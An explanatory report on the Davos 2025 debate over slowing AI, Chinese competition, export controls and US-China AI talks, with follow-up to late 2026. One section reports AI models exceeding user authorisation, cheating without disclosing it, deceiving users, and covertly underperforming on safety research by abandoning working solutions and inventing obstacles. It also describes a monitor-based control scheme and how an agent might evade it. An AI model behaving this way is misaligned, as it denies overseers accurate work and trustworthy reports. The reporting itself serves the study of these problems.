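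Ng's examples are weak evidence against slowing the most advanced models, because people were already doing this kind of work with the AI of the time. Rules like Wolf's could exempt it. Thompson had earlier put a similar argument to Wolf, that most of the good comes from AI built for particular tasks, such as protein folding, and most of the harm from AI that mimics humans. Ng's argument that AI could give everyone an army of interns was stronger, because cheap intelligence for everyone does require more general systems.

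Choi wished that progress were slower and Ross agreed that slowing down would be great, but neither thought it would happen. Ross compared the race to riding a bull that will not stop on command. Bengio thought governments could negotiate, and that in the meantime they and the companies should invest massively in safety. He thought companies also had a business reason to invest, because governments would regulate AI as it became more powerful, and a company that had not solved the safety problems would not get its system past the regulator.

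When time ran out, Thompson asked the audience to vote by show of hands. He judged the result to be 50-50 and said it "got us nothing". RCR Wireless also reported a split audience, but nobody published a count. Thompson did not specify which systems to slow, by how much, or whether competitors would do the same. He also included a reason in each option, the good that AI could do in one and time for safety and pluralistic values in the other. Neither option exactly matched Ng's view that both AI and safety research should go faster. The vote shows only that neither side had an obvious majority in that room.

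### What Hassabis said about safety

Hassabis did not discuss control or safety in his official session, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Folding Science* (2025). Ardem Patapoutian came closest when he said he was excited about AI "as long as we're a little bit careful".

Hassabis was more forthcoming with Alex Kantrowitz in London that month. *AIs Are Deceiving Their Human Evaluators* (Kantrowitz, 2025) quotes him as "very worried about deception specifically". DeepMind had seen some deception in closed test environments, and Hassabis had urged safety institutes to treat it as a "Class A" problem to monitor and prevent. His view on deception was closer to Bengio's than his Davos session suggested.

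Hassabis warned about an AI race at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Davos. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He thought rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, and their record on climate change did not encourage him. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement. He had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate.

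By July 2026, Demis Hassabis had proposed a US standards body to test the most capable AI models, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, which supervises American brokers with industry funding and government oversight. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The tests would cover cyber attacks and biological threats, and could look for deception and attempts to get round safeguards. If the danger were serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported on 14 July that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

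The plan resembles Wolf's tiered rules in exempting models below the frontier. Wolf said there was no natural threshold, but a law needs one, and Hassabis would set it using benchmark scores that the body regularly updates. He had also stopped waiting for most countries to agree, and hoped they would follow an American example instead. Amodei wanted something stricter. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes his proposal as an "FAA for AI", after the US aviation regulator, with the power to block a release from the first day, which Ng's comparison with aviation safety had left out.

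### How "find and fix" has fared

By 2026 there was much more evidence on whether developers can find and fix bad behaviour, and some of it supports Ng's view. After an incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what its user had authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. This is the process Ng described, in which a fault is found and the next version no longer has it.

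The UK AI Security Institute found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, CyberScoop reported in July 2026. This finding counts against Bengio's presumption that smarter systems would find more loopholes. The researchers suspected that the cheating came from training methods, which developers can change. The models also did not disclose that they were cheating, and when users challenged them, their replies described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

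Faults have also affected real users. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some form of deception. The list doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. Even a low rate would mean many incidents across enough tasks, because an agent that overstepped in 1% of its tasks would do so 10,000 times in a million.

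OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Ng's view. GPT-6 Astra, the model that had done so well on the test of authorisation, was doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no such gap, so Astra had corrected the earlier model's problem with authorisation but developed a new one.

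This evidence shows that agents sometimes conceal what they have done, and that a model can become better behaved in tests while remaining able to evade the people checking it. It does not show an AI that people could no longer shut down or retrain, which was Bengio's greatest fear.

### Bengio's alternative

Bengio has since founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to build the kind of AI he had asked for on the panel, with understanding but no goals of its own. He calls it "Scientist AI", and explained it at Davos in January 2026, in the same session as his exchange with Choi. Current models learn to imitate people, whereas his would learn to make predictions as the laws of physics do, regardless of who benefits. He thought developers could keep the same architecture if they changed the training objective and how they prepared the data, and that this could guarantee honesty "in a probabilistic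 sense".

Developers could use such a predictor to supervise an agent they did not trust. Each time the agent proposed an action, the predictor would estimate the probability of the action causing a particular harm, and would block the action if the probability was above a set limit. Thompson pointed out that someone would still have to set that limit. Bengio agreed, and said that society should do so, as it does for nuclear power stations, with stricter limits for worse harms.

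This design is attractive because it relies on the predictor rather than on the agent's honesty. But the predictor would have to foresee the results of plans made by a possibly cleverer agent, including plans whose individual steps all look harmless. It would also have to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened, with no record to check the estimate against. Choi's research adds another difficulty, because she wants models to keep learning after their release. Bengio warned her that a model could then change so much that its earlier safety tests no longer applied.

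## How did DeepSeek and the new US government enter the debate?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model called R1 for anyone to download two days before the AGI panel at Davos. Nicholas Thompson asked the panel about the company, and Jonathan Ross compared the AI race to riding a bull while answering a question about China. Donald Trump returned to the presidency on the day R1 came out, and by the end of the week he had repealed his predecessor's main order on AI and signed one of his own. Anyone at Davos who wanted to slow AI down therefore had to explain what China would do in the meantime and what the new American government would allow.

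### The events of January 2025

| Date | Event | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | The US Commerce Department issues the AI diffusion rule | Extends limits on chip sales to most of the world, mostly from 15 May |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | Anyone can download and run a strong reasoning model |
| 20 January | Trump takes office and repeals Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI | Ends the order's requirement that developers of the largest models report safety tests to the government |
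| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate at the White House | No law; the companies plan to invest $500 billion in US data centres over four years |
| 23 January | Trump addresses Davos by video | No law; he promises to make the United States the "world capital" of AI |
| 23 January | Trump signs his own order on AI | Officials must review what agencies did under Biden's order and write a new plan within 180 days |

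Export controls are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad, usually enforced through licences. The United States stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, then designed the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, for Chinese customers. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, but sales of a weaker chip, the H20, were still legal in January 2025.

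The diffusion rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was meant to stop China from getting chips through other countries. It let 18 close allies buy chips with few restrictions and kept the ban on sales to China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. Most other countries, including Switzerland, would have been limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, although approved companies could get more. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted open-weight models.

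Trump's repeal did not affect the chip rules, which were based on separate export laws. His own order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made American dominance in AI the official aim. In part of his Davos address included in the World Economic Forum's (2025) podcast, he said American oil and gas would help make the country "the world capital of artificial intelligence and crypto". He spoke late in the afternoon in Davos, after both the AGI panel and "Technology in the World", so the speakers at those sessions could not respond to him there.

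### What DeepSeek had built

Thompson told the AGI panel that DeepSeek had trained its model on very little data and seemed to have equalled the best of OpenAI and Claude. According to the Digital Watch transcript, Ross corrected him, saying the company had used 14 or 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta had used for Llama, and about 2,000 chips for a little longer than normal.

Ross was right, but his figures describe V3, the model DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800 chips. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. The full training process took 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek priced these at $2 each to reach its famous total of $5.576 million, which excludes the company's earlier research and failed experiments.

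DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, so that it worked through a problem before answering. This step cost far less than V3's original training, and the company put it at $294,000 in a *Nature* paper of September 2025.

Ross also said DeepSeek was good at marketing, and accused it of "scraping the data" from OpenAI as one of OpenAI's largest customers. Developers call it distillation when they train a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Ross argued that other companies had to learn from the "dregs of the Internet", while DeepSeek had started from better material. He offered no evidence on stage. In the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that its web data included answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied that it had collected them on purpose. The dispute matters because a company that learns from a rival's answers may be able to follow closely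 but not take the lead.

### Why DeepSeek seemed absent from Davos

Digital Watch listed DeepSeek as largely missing from the meeting. That is a fair description of the official programme, but DeepSeek did come up in interviews around it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in Davos on 22 January that DeepSeek's new model was very impressive and that people should take Chinese progress seriously. The next day Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which it could not discuss because of US export controls.

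Dario Amodei repeated that number in interviews and later corrected it. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published at the end of January, he explained that the reports described a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. He did not know whether the total was right. If it was, the chips cost about $1 billion, and DeepSeek trained V3 on only about 4% of them. The $5.6 million is therefore a poor measure of what it costs to run such a company.

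Public interest in R1 peaked after most people had left Davos. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% on Monday 27 January, three days after the meeting closed. Digital Watch's overall report mentions the resulting stock market losses, so its assessment of the programme draws on information that the speakers did not have.

Amodei thought investors had misunderstood what was new. He considered V3 the real innovation because of its efficient engineering, and thought R1 mostly reproduced what OpenAI had already done with its o1 model. He suspected R1 attracted so much attention partly because users could see its reasoning, unlike o1's.

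He also argued that V3's low cost was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year, and that V3 was still about a factor of two behind American models from a year earlier. V3 would therefore have been on trend if it cost an eighth as much as those models. He said Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that meant $30 million, V3 cost a little under a fifth as much. Amodei was writing about a competitor and did not publish Anthropic's exact figure, but his argument does not require a very precise one.

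### Open and closed models

Ross concluded from DeepSeek that "open always wins." He compared open models with Linux, a free operating system that people once dismissed as insecure and buggy but that now runs much of the world's computing. He thought models would not stay special for long, because a model is easy to distribute once someone has paid to develop it. Running it still takes chips, so he expected countries to fight over compute.

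Thomas Wolf preferred open models because he did not think one or two companies working in private could decide which values AI should have. That morning he had spoken to someone from a charity that was adapting a model from Hugging Face for medical use, and he wanted people like this to have a say.

Andrew Ng said opponents of open source had been using China as a "bugbear". Many of the leading open-weight models already came from China, and he thought that might be fine. But if Western countries did not want China to be the world's only supplier, they would have to keep releasing good models.

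The supply of open-weight models has moved in the direction Ng warned about. As of 3 December 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, highest among open-weight models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Amazon released the weights of Ergo that week as an American alternative, but Kimi was ahead of it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

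The leading American companies chose to keep their best models closed, which lets them sell the models without giving competitors a copy. They were not responding to government restrictions on open models. The plan Trump ordered in January 2025 came out that July and encouraged companies to release them.

Ross's prediction has been less accurate. The strongest models in late 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all closed, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. Linux was a poor comparison because thousands of people can cheaply contribute improvements to software, whereas one company usually has to pay for a whole training run. That company can also decide to stop releasing its weights. Alibaba, which had released many open models, launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to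 US Rivals* (November 2026).

A gap of a few months also limits how much safety a country gets from keeping its own models closed. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that Moonshot removed material on cyber attacks from Kimi's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model Moonshot published still scored far higher than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

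### The case for a Western lead

Amodei made the strongest argument at Davos that it matters who develops AGI first. On the official panel of 23 January, he asked the audience to imagine China controlling 10 million virtual minds, each smarter than any Nobel Prize winner. He said dictators had always needed people to carry out their orders, which limited how terrible they could be. AI could do that work instead, watching the population and perhaps flying fleets of drones. He was much less sure of a good outcome on this issue than in science, where he thought "the wind is at our back".

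Thompson asked whether the danger lay in a dictatorship having AI or in the technology itself, and Amodei said both. He worried that AI might stabilise autocracies and destabilise democracies, and he hoped to counter this by using AI to improve public services, public debate and perhaps the courts. An American lead in AI would address only the threat from foreign dictatorships. An elected leader who wanted to stay in power illegally would also need fewer willing officials and soldiers if AI could replace them.

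Ruth Porat of Alphabet agreed that the West had to stay ahead and compared AI with cyber security, where the best defence is to be ahead of the attackers. According to the Digital Watch transcript, she said the US led by "at least a year" in both models and chips, but that its lead had been wider two years before.

Her figure for models was probably too high. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024, about four months before R1, and Amodei thought the two models had similar results. He thought V3 was close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Her claim about chips was better supported. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, had just written that the best chips from China's Huawei were "substantially less capable" than Nvidia's, and that China might not be able to make enough of them.

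Porat wanted regulation that favoured innovation and did not put "sand in the gears". The only measure she named was the diffusion rule. Heads of state had told her they wanted to work with American companies but would find other partners if they had to. Alphabet sells computing services around the world, so it stood to lose from the rule. But her point applies to any supplier, because a country that cannot buy enough American chips has a reason to try Chinese ones.

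The Trump administration accepted much of this argument. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Officials said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

### Whether export controls could keep that lead

Zurich lists export controls among the subjects of Amodei's interview at Zurich House, and he gave his full reasoning in the essay. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and he expected several American companies to have that many chips by 2026 or 2027. If China also got them, both countries would have powerful AI, and he feared that China would use more of its AI for military purposes. If China could not get them, he expected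 the United States and its allies to be alone in the lead, at least for a while.

DeepSeek did not change his mind. Companies use the money they save through efficiency to train better models, so he thought greater efficiency would make each chip more valuable and the controls more important. He also denied that DeepSeek had proved the controls useless. Some of its chips had been legal when it bought them, and others, including the H20, were still legal; he wanted the government to ban those too. Any H100s must have been smuggled, but he thought $100 billion of chips would be far harder to hide than $1 billion.

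Amodei thought a short lead could become a long one, because AI would help its owners build better AI. Thompson had called a similar idea the "most wrong idea in Davos". Mark Rutte of NATO gave a reason to doubt that leads last. He said the Ukrainians had to introduce new technology every two weeks because the Russians copied it within two weeks. Drones are much easier to copy than a data centre, so his example is a better argument against relying on secret methods than against controlling chips.

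Ross defended sanctions in general on different grounds, saying he would rather countries fought each other with sanctions than with bombs. Amodei said he wanted to deny China military dominance, but not the benefits of AI in medicine and science. That would be difficult in practice, since a hospital and an army can use the same chips.

In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, which in effect stopped its sale to China, but in July it allowed sales again. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25% cut for the US government, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026) describes. Amodei returned to Davos the following month, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quotes him comparing the sales to "selling nuclear weapons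 to North Korea".

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). Such smuggling would weaken Amodei's argument only if it involved very large numbers of chips, since he had never expected the controls to stop tens of thousands from being smuggled.

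Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders under this changeable policy. Amodei had expected that several companies would be able to build good reasoning models only for a short time, before training became more expensive. That period has lasted longer than he expected, but nobody can tell from this alone whether strict controls would have failed, because the United States did not keep them strict.

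### Bengio's case for talks with China

Yoshua Bengio had visited China a couple of times in the previous two years because he thought the leading countries needed to talk. He accepted that a race was pushing companies to put capability before safety, but he did not think people had to "just let go and just hope for the best". The United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated over nuclear weapons during the Cold War because neither wanted a nuclear winter. He thought the United States and China would have a similar shared interest once they understood that both could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

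This is a good answer to the claim that rivals never cooperate, but the comparison is imperfect. Everyone could see what a nuclear weapon did, whereas the experts on Bengio's own panel disagreed about whether AI could escape control. A government that thinks the danger is small, or that it will win, has less reason to accept limits. Amodei's essay conflicts with Bengio's proposal, since China might see little reason to trust a country trying to secure a lasting lead over it.

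Bengio himself raised the problem of verification and said people were working on it. Early arms treaties relied on satellites, which could count missile silos. A satellite can also find a large data centre but cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the computers or to trustworthy records of their use, and companies would worry about losing trade secrets. Even then, someone could copy a finished model onto a few disks and run it elsewhere.

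Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi went further at their Washington summit in September 2026, where they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. They called it a dialogue on "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that both governments confirmed the channel, although China's one-page statement had few details.

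Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. After the summit, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

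So Bengio was right that the two countries could reach agreements about AI risk while competing. Their agreements are still modest. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the new channel, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. None of the announced steps limits how capable a model either country may build, so the two governments have not yet had to work out how to verify compliance with such a limit.
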